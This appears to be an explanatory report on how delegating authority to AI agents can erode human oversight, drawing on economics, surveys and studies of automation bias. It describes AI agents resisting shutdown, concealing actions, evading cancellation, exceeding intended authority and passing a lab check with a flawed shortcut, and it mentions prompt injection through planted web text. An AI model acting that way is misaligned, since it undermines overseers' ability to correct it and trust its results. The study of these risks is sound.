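# Loss of control through delegation: AI agents with internet access and economic, military or diplomatic decision rights

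## What it means to delegate authority to an AI agent and keep control of it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system, with few or no human instructions in between. People and institutions are letting these agents make more decisions and giving them more means to act, often including open access to the internet. Loss of control through delegation is the possibility that these grants of authority, each sensible when made, will together leave people unable to understand, correct or take back what they have handed over, even though no one chose that outcome.

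A hypothetical office of sixty people uses an AI agent to help buy paper, toner, chairs and laptops. At first the agent reads the stock list and the suppliers' catalogues and suggests orders, which the office manager places by hand. Some months later the agent also fills in the order forms, and the manager approves each one with a click. The manager almost never refuses an order and approving them takes time, so in the second year the office gives the agent a company card with a monthly limit and lets it buy on its own.

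All of this is delegation, which means giving an agent a task and some freedom to decide how to do it. The arrangements differ in who holds the decision right, the authority to make a choice that takes effect without anyone else's approval. The manager holds it as long as each purchase needs the manager's click, an arrangement engineers call having a human in the loop. Once the agent has the card, it holds the decision right for every purchase under the limit. The office is the agent's deployer, the organisation that puts it to work, and the manager is now an overseer instead of a buyer, responsible for watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong.

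An agent's permissions are whatever it is technically able to do through the accounts, tools and networks it can reach. Its intended authority is what the person delegating meant it to do, which may be narrower. Suppose a manager gives an agent a payment card and a login at a copier supplier so that it can buy office supplies. The card works for any purchase under its limit, and the login may also allow the agent to sign a three-year maintenance contract. If the agent signs one, it stays within its permissions but exceeds its intended authority. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), an analysis of the security of agent software, describes failures of this kind, in which a system's permissions formally allow an action that goes against what the organisation wanted.

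Keeping control depends on oversight, which has four parts: seeing what the agent does, understanding it, stopping it and undoing its effects. Each can fail separately. A manager who can freeze the agent's card in seconds, but sees only a monthly statement, may find out weeks too late that they should have frozen it. A full log of orders can show that the agent bought forty chairs but not why. A supplier will usually take the chairs back, but nobody can recall a confidential price list that the agent has emailed to the wrong firm.

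### Signing and deciding

Economists study delegation as the principal-agent problem. A principal hands work to an agent, usually a person or a firm, who knows more about the work and whose interests differ somewhat from the principal's. Close monitoring takes time and money, so the principal gets less than it would from a perfectly loyal agent whose work it could fully observe. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies this frame to agents built on language models and calls the gap between the intended and actual outcomes agency loss. Agency loss can occur even if the software has no desires of its own, because its instructions may not fully capture what the principal wants. A purchasing agent told to minimise the price per unit, for example, may buy far more toner than the office needs because toner is cheaper by the pallet.

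*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information, even if someone else has formal authority.

In their model a boss and a subordinate have to pick one of several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. Some projects are harmful enough that neither would choose blindly. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. A boss who has found out picks the project that suits her best, worth B. A boss who has not, but whose subordinate has, does best to sign whatever the subordinate proposes, because the subordinate's favourite still brings her a fraction α of B on average and a blind choice could bring a loss. Her expected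 payoff is therefore

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is what the investigating costs her. The middle term is the rubber stamp. In effect the subordinate decides with probability (1 − E)·e. If e is 0.9, that comes to 9% of the time when the boss finds out nine times in ten, and 81% of the time when she finds out one time in ten. Her formal right to decide is the same in both cases.

In the model, the boss also keeps investigating until the marginal cost equals the marginal benefit, (1 − αe)·B. That benefit is 0.75B when α and e are both 0.5, but only 0.19B when both are 0.9. A boss with an able and mostly well-aligned subordinate therefore has good reason to check less often, and this sound decision about attention shifts real authority to the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole find the same shift when one boss has many subordinates and when decisions are urgent. For AI, the corresponding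 number is how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats as something designers still have to establish.

A manager who approves thirty of the purchasing agent's orders before lunch without opening a catalogue has formal authority over all thirty but real authority over very few. Most of the control has therefore already passed to the agent by the time it gets the company card. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes the general point that an AI decision-support system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

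Buying on the card resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the boss may review the decision afterwards and reverse it. Reversing it has drawbacks, so she will do so only when leaving the decision in place would be worse for her. Many slightly wrong decisions therefore stand, such as a purchase of office chairs that aren't quite right.

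Only part of the model applies to software. For Aghion and Tirole, the principal's loss of control increases the subordinate's initiative, since a subordinate who expects to get his way works harder at finding good projects. A software agent presumably needs no such encouragement to search a catalogue, so the office mainly saves the manager's time. Aghion and Tirole also assume that a boss with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's decision. *Behavioural feasible set* finds a similar premise across the economic theories of delegation it reviews, which is that the organisation ultimately sets, and can revise, the boundaries of what it delegates. The loss of control that worries AI researchers occurs when the organisation can no longer set or revise those boundaries.

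### Degrees of agency

How hard an agent is to oversee depends partly on what kind of system it is. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) proposes four traits that raise a system's agency, especially in combination. It treats agency as a matter of degree and does not include consciousness in its account of agency.

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it. "Order five boxes of A4 from the usual supplier" leaves little open, and "keep the office supplied" leaves nearly everything open.
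- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective, such as the lowest spending per employee.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or rest on predictions about a distant future. An agent that buys little in spring because it expects a discount in autumn is planning in this sense.

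Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes up the notes. A more agentic system takes only the topic and goes through the literature by itself, so its user no longer needs to, or no longer can, say which papers are relevant. Chan and colleagues distinguish this agency from mere autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they do a fixed job inside the factory, so by their account the robots have autonomy without agency.

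Removing the approval click from the purchasing agent increases its directness of impact without changing its other traits. Those traits can also increase while the click stays in place. Over a few software updates, an agent that fills in forms can become one that pursues a yearly budget target through hundreds of connected orders. The manager still approves each order but has not seen the plan needed to make sense of it. Chan and colleagues warn that analysing a single decision is probably not enough to understand the reasons for a long series of them.

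### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes loss of control as occurring when one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that misbehaves for a few hours until someone switches it off falls well short of this description.

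They distinguish an active form from a passive one. In active loss of control, AI systems act to undermine human control, for example by concealing what they do, disabling monitoring tools or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people adopt AI so broadly, and rely on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions, that human control weakens without any such act. A purchasing agent would be a small active case if it opened a second supplier account to keep ordering after the office had cancelled it. It would be a passive case if the one employee who knew the suppliers had left, the records made sense only to the agent's software, and a manager who doubted an order had nothing to check it against.

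Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control: AI systems capable of undermining control, a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. That opportunity depends on the importance of the systems an agent touches, the channels through which it can affect the world, and its permissions. Experts disagree sharply about this scenario. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

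People can passively lose control to an obedient AI agent if they can no longer check its work or manage without it, so this risk remains even if AI systems never turn against their overseers. The accounts and network access that an office grants for convenience contribute to both passive and active loss of control. They deepen the office's reliance on the agent, and they would give a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with what people intended, the opportunity to act against its overseers.

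### The argument in steps

The case for worrying about delegation runs as follows.

1. People give AI agents wider authority over time, in the form of more decisions and more accounts, tools and networks with which to carry them out.
2. People's ability to see, understand, stop and undo what the agents do does not grow at the same rate.
3. Some errors, and some aims that differ from what people intended, therefore persist.
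4. Meanwhile people come to depend on the agents, so that taking authority back becomes costly.
5. So people can lose control of important decisions without anyone having made a single decision to give it up.

The conclusion is about what can happen, not how likely it is. Few people dispute that agents are being given more authority, given the commercial and military advantages. Dependence alone is not alarming, since offices already depend on electricity and on their accountants. The argument rests mostly on the claim that oversight lags behind the spread of agents. If tools for monitoring and reversing agents' actions improved as fast as agents spread, the office would find errors while it could still easily take the card back, and the later steps of the argument would be weaker. If oversight does lag, dependence becomes dangerous, because the deployer can't find the system's faults and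 relies on it too much to switch it off.

None of the steps requires anyone to be careless. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model checks less because checking is no longer worth the effort, and she is right about each individual decision. She may still be wrong overall if approving a thousand decisions unexamined also loses her the knowledge she would need to examine the next one. The model omits this effect, since investigating does not get harder for her the more often she skips it. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment extends the argument from single organisations to the economy, culture and the state.

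### From Wiener to collective disempowerment

The mathematician Norbert Wiener set out much of this long before anyone built an AI agent on a language model. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that people can always intervene in a machine's operation because they made it. He granted that people may be able to understand any machine sooner or later, but they might do so only after it had finished its task, so that human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". His modest evidence was that programs that learned to play checkers could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice, using tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

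Wiener's examples show that a stop button is not enough, because the machine's owner may lack the information to know when to use it. A patient with ataxia, similarly, has healthy muscles but cannot stand up because he has no sense of where his limbs are. A bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also compared the intelligent machine to a slave, whose master wants him to be both intelligent and obedient but cannot have both completely. He thought a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his duller Roman owner. In the terms of the model Aghion and Tirole published 37 years later, such a slave had real authority without formal authority.

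Wiener mostly had in mind a single fast machine and its slower owner. Later writers considered what happens as many such relationships accumulate. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who imagines human control over "levers of power" gradually becoming less effective, perhaps with no single point when people agree that things have gone wrong.

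Chan and colleagues use the term collective disempowerment for a loss of people's capacity to decide together how to govern their communities. They describe several ways power could diffuse away from all humans. A society might hand a whole function, such as setting tax policy, to a system in one step. Or separate groups might each delegate a little more because each has an incentive to, while the shared danger is never large enough to worry any one of them. Even if the systems decided well, people would lose part of self-government, which requires them to understand why their institutions decide as they do. Chan and colleagues also consider a different outcome, in which power concentrates in the few people who build and run the systems. They insist that ceding power to AI is not inevitable and would result from collective human decisions. That fits the numbered argument, whose conclusion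 is only that people can give up control without anyone making one large decision.

### The objection that people have always delegated

Rulers, owners and voters have long delegated decisions to people who knew more than they did. Hanson argues that research on principal-agent problems has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal, though it has identified many other things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy information about results and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. The losses from delegation in these models are modest, even though the models typically assume perfectly rational agents. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom would be worse off with more capable ones.

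Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, reply that the loss Christiano fears falls largely outside principal-agent models. These models estimate the size of agency rents, the extra gains an agent gets because its principal cannot see everything, but not what agents do with them afterwards. AI agents might collect only ordinary rents, and the damage would come later, when they used the wealth and influence they had built up. This removes the apparent conflict between the economics and Christiano's worry but gives no evidence for it, so those who think AI is a special case still need to argue for that, as Hanson demands.

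Dykstra gives an argument that does not depend on how intelligent the agent is. Institutions took centuries to build the mechanisms that hold people accountable when work is delegated to them, and software agents come without these mechanisms. A colleague who signs off on a purchase has to answer questions about it, may face sanctions and bears legal duties. An agent's approval makes no one responsible unless somebody has designed the surrounding system to assign responsibility. Meetings, sign-offs and audits suit the speed at which people work and cannot keep up with the output of agents. Outsiders can steer an agent through whatever it reads, for instance by planting instructions in a supplier's web page, which security researchers call prompt injection. Outsiders can also manipulate a human buyer, but organisations know that kind of fraud and train their staff against it. People also say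 when they do not know something, and their colleagues have learned to read their hesitations. Current AI systems write in nearly the same confident tone whether or not they have good grounds, and their expressed confidence is only weakly related to their reliability.

Dykstra concedes that delegating to people is not safe either, citing insider threats, groupthink and the diffusion of responsibility. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, go further, arguing that many systems without computers raise the same problems. They divide accountability into responsibility for a choice, answerability (giving reasons to someone entitled to ask for them) and exposure to sanctions. They describe a personnel officer who ranks job applicants with rating software. She was poorly trained, her managers push her to use the tool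 in every case, and she has no time to assess the candidates herself. Even if she gives her reasons truthfully, they will be inadequate, because she does not know that the software is unsuited to the post. Punishing her would not produce accountability either, because management caused much of the failure, even though a person signed off at every stage.

So human and software delegation differ in degree, a claim Dykstra supports with analysis but not measurement. Some of the differences look easier to fix than others. The office could settle responsibility this week by naming the person who answers for the agent's purchases. The difference in pace is harder to fix because the office uses the agent to save the manager's time, and reviewing every order properly would use that time up again.

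## Why the authority given to agents keeps widening

The sixty-person office dropped the manager's approval click because each click took time and almost never changed an order. That calculation alone can start to widen an agent's authority. Competition adds to the pressure because firms work faster without human review. Success does too, because people hand more to an agent that has served them well. Once staff and procedures have adjusted to the agent, going back is harder than it would have been at the start.

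### The price of a review

A small model shows when a review is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that an agent's action is wrong, c the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, L the loss from a wrong action that goes through, and k the cost of one review. On average a review prevents a loss of p × c × L, so it pays for society as a whole when

p × c × L > k

Part of the loss usually falls on customers, suppliers or strangers. If the deployer bears only a share s of it, reviewing pays for the deployer when

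s × p × c × L > k

Suppose that one purchase order in a hundred is wrong, that the manager catches 80% of the wrong ones, that each one she misses costs $1,000, and that checking an order costs $5 of her time. The office bears half the loss, and the other half falls on suppliers, who have to take back desks they cut to measure. Each review prevents an average loss of $8, including $4 for the office. After the cost of her time, a review leaves society $3 better off but the office $1 worse off, so the office stops reviewing.

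Later the agent improves, and the office gives it larger matters to handle. With c, s and k unchanged, the figures develop like this:

| Stage | Error rate (p) | Loss per error (L) | Loss prevented per review | Deployer's part of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | $1,000 | $8 | $4 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 0.5% | $1,000 | $4 | $2 |
| It also takes on matters twice as large | 0.5% | $2,000 | $8 | $4 |

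In the second row, skipping the review is right for everyone. At that point, somebody is likely to suggest that such a reliable agent could also handle the furniture leases, and the larger sums bring the gap back. The office has no reason to notice, because a review never saves it more than $4.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that an 80% catch rate is too high. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Claude Code is its agent for writing software. In manual mode, the agent asks permission before it acts, and users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and, partway through, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. At that rate, a review in the table's first row prevents $1.36 of loss, so paying $5 for it makes sense for society only if a wrong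 action costs more than about $3,700. The testers had no project of their own at stake, so engineers reviewing actions on their own systems may do better.

To fix this, Anthropic handed approval to a second AI system, a classifier meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In the model, a check this effective is worth $8.90 to society and $4.45 to the deployer, and it costs very little to run, so both gain. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still get through. The change also transfers the power to approve actions from the user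 to the classifier.

### Rare, correlated and late losses

L is an average, and a firm that estimates it from its own experience leaves out any kind of loss it has not yet had. Suppose each order also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 million loss, perhaps because the agent sends every client's bank details to a fraudster. That adds $10 to the expected loss per order, as much as all the ordinary errors in the table's first row combined. Yet a firm that places 50,000 orders a year has only about a 5% chance of such a loss in any one year. A loss that large may bankrupt the firm and leave others to bear the rest of it, so s tends to be smallest where L is largest.

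The model also treats errors as independent. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) warns that many agents run on the same underlying models, so a fault in one widely used model reaches every agent built on it. A thousand wrong orders that would be a nuisance to a supplier over a year can empty its warehouse if they all arrive in one morning. Automated reviewers have the same weakness, because offices that run the same classifier will tend to miss the same things.

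Delay also distorts the calculation. If an error takes eight months to surface, the deployer decides whether reviews are worthwhile without counting it, and so underestimates p. By the time the error surfaces, people have based other decisions on it, and L has grown.

All three omissions make reviewing look less valuable than it is, so a deployer that calculates that value honestly from its own records can still stop reviewing too early.

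### Rivals, trust and reorganisation

A firm that keeps reviewing its agents' orders is at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. With the numbers from the first row, an office that checks every order pays $6 per order: $5 for the check and $1 for its share of the cost of errors the manager misses. A rival that checks nothing pays only its share of the cost of errors, which is $5. The office that checks also works more slowly, and that may matter more than the extra dollar. Anthropic reports that programmers on its team and enterprise plans who use auto mode deliver about 25% more code changes than those who don't. The keenest programmers may also be the first to switch it on, so auto mode may not explain the whole difference.

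Fear of falling behind can lead people to give agents more authority before anyone has measured a gain. A memo to Amazon's software engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), says that those who do not take the time to learn "risk being left behind", and that AI will be central to software engineering whatever the best practices turn out to be. Parts of Amazon had been measuring teams by how much text their AI models process and how many people adopt the tools. The memo calls these metrics deeply flawed, because a team can raise them without achieving anything for customers, but adds that for now they correlate well with results. It does not tell engineers to drop reviews, but an engineer whose team has a target for AI use has one more reason to let the agent carry on.

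People tend to trust agents more as they use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Some of this increase may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. But the longest stretches of unsupervised work also lengthened steadily, without jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust contributed alongside better software.

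A clean record supports less trust than it seems to. If 1% of orders are wrong and the manager catches 80% of those, she has about a 9% chance of finding no errors in 300 orders. If she catches only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, the chance is about two in three. Her inattention makes a clean record more likely, and that record then becomes a reason to stop having her check orders. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention in people who approve many actions in a row, makes such records more common.

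Finally, managers reorganise work around the agent. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, found that the few companies with large gains from AI had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, while others had inserted AI into existing ones. At Nuro, a self-driving company and Anthropic customer, agents do research overnight and present finished code changes in the morning, so staff review a result instead of a series of steps. Garner Health, another customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on lists of permitted commands that staff used to maintain by hand.

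Reorganisation can raise k, the cost of a review. When the office's experienced buyer leaves and nobody replaces her, checking an order properly means looking up suppliers and prices that she knew by heart. If that raises the cost of a review from $5 to $9, the review costs more than the $8 it saves, and skipping it becomes right for society as well as for the office. The office's first decision to skip reviews was wrong for society by $3 an order, but it now looks correct because its consequences made reviews more expensive.

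### Five incentives and the charge of determinism

In 2023, when few AI agent products existed, Chan and colleagues listed five reasons to expect AI systems to become more agentic. The first is economic advantage, because a more agentic system needs less human labour and can search among solutions its designers would never have specified. Their example of such a solution is the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked confusing but turned out to be strong. A reviewer who could veto odd-looking moves would probably have vetoed it, so review can block some of an agent's best ideas as well as take time.

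Armed forces have a similar incentive, since each may fear that a rival will gain an edge by removing slow human decisions. Scientific curiosity and prestige also motivate researchers, companies and states, even when they see the danger. Chan and colleagues quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet" even though he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. They also point to the lack of regulatory barriers, which has changed a little since they wrote. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that a few jurisdictions had begun to make safety practices legal requirements, though most of these practices remained voluntary.

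The fifth reason, emergent agency, does not depend on incentives, because general improvements can make a system more agentic even if nobody intended it. For example, language models learned to predict the next word in text, but their multi-step reasoning improved greatly when users simply asked them to think step by step.

Deployed AI systems often fail, but Chan and colleagues consider this a weak deterrent to deployment compared with the pressure from hype and the money already invested. They cite repeated cycles in which organisations deployed systems that then failed.

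Critics could call this account technologically deterministic. Treating AI progress as inevitable would excuse the people who build the systems, remove the reason to regulate them, and neglect the social structures that shape how people use technology. Chan and colleagues accept that determinism is dangerous but deny that studying future harms requires it, since a person can campaign to ban certain uses of agents and also work on limiting the damage in case the campaign fails. They admit that such work can make the technology seem inevitable, and recommend that researchers frame it carefully.

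This is a better defense of the researchers than of the forecast. A stronger answer is that the incentives depend on rules that people can change. In the first row of the table, the office stops reviewing because s, its share of the loss, is 0.5. If a court or legislature made it bear more than 62.5% of the loss, reviewing would be worthwhile for the office too, and competitors under the same rule would gain nothing by skipping it. It is harder to say whether a whole society could still reverse the widening of agents' authority once it depends on them.

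### How far delegation has gone

Most delegation is still brief. In Anthropic's autonomy study, the median Claude Code turn, the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The longest turn in a thousand, however, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

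Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The irreversible share is small, but it amounts to about 8,000 actions in that sample. Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic could not see reviews that its customers carried out later in their own systems, so the true level of oversight may be higher.

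Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, against 5% for newcomers. This suggests that many had switched from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong, so the rise in automatic approval probably does not mean that they stopped watching. However, the evidence comes mostly from programmers, who can read the agent's output and usually restore an earlier version of their files, advantages that a purchasing manager lacks.

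The tools that people give their agents show a clearer trend. Stein collected 177,436 of them, all published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software and data. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, such as by editing files or sending payments, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, while the share of tools that only read or analyse fell. General-purpose tools, which can operate a whole browser or computer, rose from 41% to 50%. Software work accounted for 90% of downloads. Most tools for action served medium-stakes occupations, but finance had far more of them than one would expect for such a high-stakes field.

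Downloads are weak evidence of delegation, as Stein acknowledges. They record installations rather than actions, and may mostly show what developers are trying out. The data also exclude private tools, which could be more consequential. Still, producing new tools takes less and less human effort. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new tool packages in January 2025 and in 62% a year later, so it keeps getting easier to connect an agent to another system.

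AI agents' autonomy varies by type of product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and graded them from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 or 5. A person configures a business agent step by step at level 1 or 2, but the agent then often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a change in a database. HubSpot's agents, for example, require approval for actions by default, but those that start automatically can work in the background without it.

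Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that act autonomously had none. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. They worked from documents and did not test the products, so a missing entry may mean that a safeguard exists but was not disclosed. A deployer choosing an agent lacks the same information and so has to guess at p. Governments face a larger version of this problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

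Adoption by organisations is rising but uneven. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue who said their firm was scaling up agents, beyond experiments and pilots, grew from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. Within any single business function, the overall figure was between 3% and 12%, with IT highest and manufacturing lowest. AI in general is used far more widely. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used the leading systems every week by early 2026, including over half the population in some countries but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. People delegate very little when they ask a chatbot a question, so these figures are a better guide to how many people could deploy agents than to how many already do.

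### Where authority has shrunk or stalled

Some firms have pulled back from letting agents act without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, compared two surveys by the technology outlet VentureBeat about changes that agents make to live systems without such review. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allowed some of these changes or were preparing to within a year, compared with 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

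A month is a short time for such a swing, and the two surveys reached different groups of self-selected readers, with only 140 respondents in August. The mix of respondents does not explain all of it, because the decline was even steeper among those who make the final purchasing decisions, from 88% to 61%. Plumb found no established cause, but experience with failures may have contributed. Of the August respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% said that an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw within the past year. Such failures raise a deployer's estimate of p, and they also raise s, because the loss falls on the deployer when customers are angry. If such failures caused the decline, Chan and colleagues underrated failure as a barrier, at least where the deployer can't pass the damage on.

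The following month, Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) also reported that fear of rogue agents was leading firms to limit the agents' autonomy.

Elsewhere, adoption stalled without any scare. Tinkoff and colleagues found that at companies with less than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling up agents stayed at 22% from 2025 to 2026. About a fifth of all respondents said operating costs had constrained their use of AI, and the share that credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The simple model leaves out the price of the agent, which can make delegation not worthwhile even when reviews cost nothing.

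Developers have also pulled back at times by pausing training. Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported one such pause at the start of September. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents with its agents, according to Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. Pausing training delays future models but doesn't reduce the permissions of agents already in use. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

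## How human oversight weakens as agents do more

Suppose the sixty-person office now runs twenty agents, which buy supplies, answer suppliers, book travel and chase unpaid invoices. Each takes 300 actions a day, so together they take 6,000. A reviewer who spends one minute on each action can check 480 in an eight-hour day, or 8% of the total. Checking every action would take 12.5 people, more than a fifth of the staff.

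The office could instead install a filter that flags the riskiest-looking 2% of actions, or 120 a day. One reviewer can spend four minutes on each, but nobody looks at the other 5,880. If 1% of all actions are wrong and the filter flags 90% of those, six errors a day still go through unseen. To learn about them, someone has to check a sample of the unflagged actions. A sample of 50 a day takes most of an hour to check and contains one of these errors about once every twenty working days.

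Adding agents makes this worse because the reviewer's day stays the same length. With forty agents, the same filter flags 240 actions a day, leaving the reviewer two minutes for each. The office can then hire a second reviewer or set the filter to flag fewer actions. Flagging fewer seems harmless because nobody counts the errors that get through.

Even one minute per action may be optimistic. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a 7,230-word log that takes about half an hour to read.

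### Paying attention

A reviewer with enough time also has to stay alert. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. It cites experiments from around 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for rare faults, so an alarm has to do it, and then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators log the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

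A manager who approves an AI agent's orders is more active than an operator watching a dial, but she still develops approval fatigue when nearly every order is fine. She is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence against it. Researchers have studied this bias in cockpits, hospitals and armed forces.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a large experiment on it. They recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the value was correct. In fact the researchers had prepared the values by hand and planted errors in some of them. They varied three conditions at random:

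- whether people who marked a value as wrong also had to enter the right one
- whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus of 75 pence.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which contained errors. People who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work had led to fewer false alarms but more missed errors, which is a worse result for someone overseeing agents if a false alarm takes a few minutes and a missed error costs $1,000. A manager has the same reason to approve an order if refusing it means she has to find another supplier.

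Neither the bonus nor the first three values made a difference. The result for the first three values is surprising, because Bengio and colleagues cite other research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped how people used it later. Participants who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did, although fewer than half of the participants answered the survey about their attitudes.

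Participants caught 82% of values with mistakes such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. They averaged 48 seconds on each of the later tables, close to the office's one minute per action. At that pace, a reviewer may notice a mistyped price but miss an order that breaks the terms of a contract.

Crowdworkers may be unusually careless, however. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Among the nine, the bias was much weaker in studies that tested experts on their real work. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no reason to check carefully. The bonus in the trial by Beck and colleagues did not help, which is some evidence against this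 explanation, but 75 pence for one person in ten is a weak incentive. An experienced buyer checking her own office's orders would probably do better than these participants.

### Understanding what an agent did

An agent can also produce a correct result by a bad method, which a reviewer who checks only the result will miss. Passi and Singh found an example during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers test how well AI agents do ordinary laboratory tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent didn't follow this method, but it passed because its figures fell within the permitted margin.

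When the team reviewed how the agent had reached those figures, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but the same method with another fly could have given a wrong answer that looked just as tidy. The laboratory could compare the result with a known answer, which people using agents for new work don't have.

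The lead researcher also described an error that is harder to spot. In another task, the agent labels each video frame according to whether a fly's leg is on the ground or swinging. The programming language Python numbers frames from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one frame. The program still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. As a quick check, the researcher plots the movements of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. This catches gross mistakes but can miss a one-frame shift, because the legs can still appear to alternate.

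From this work, Passi and Singh derive four conditions for effective oversight:

- knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails
- observation of its actions, including the steps between request and result
- control over what it may do
- intervention in time to correct failures.

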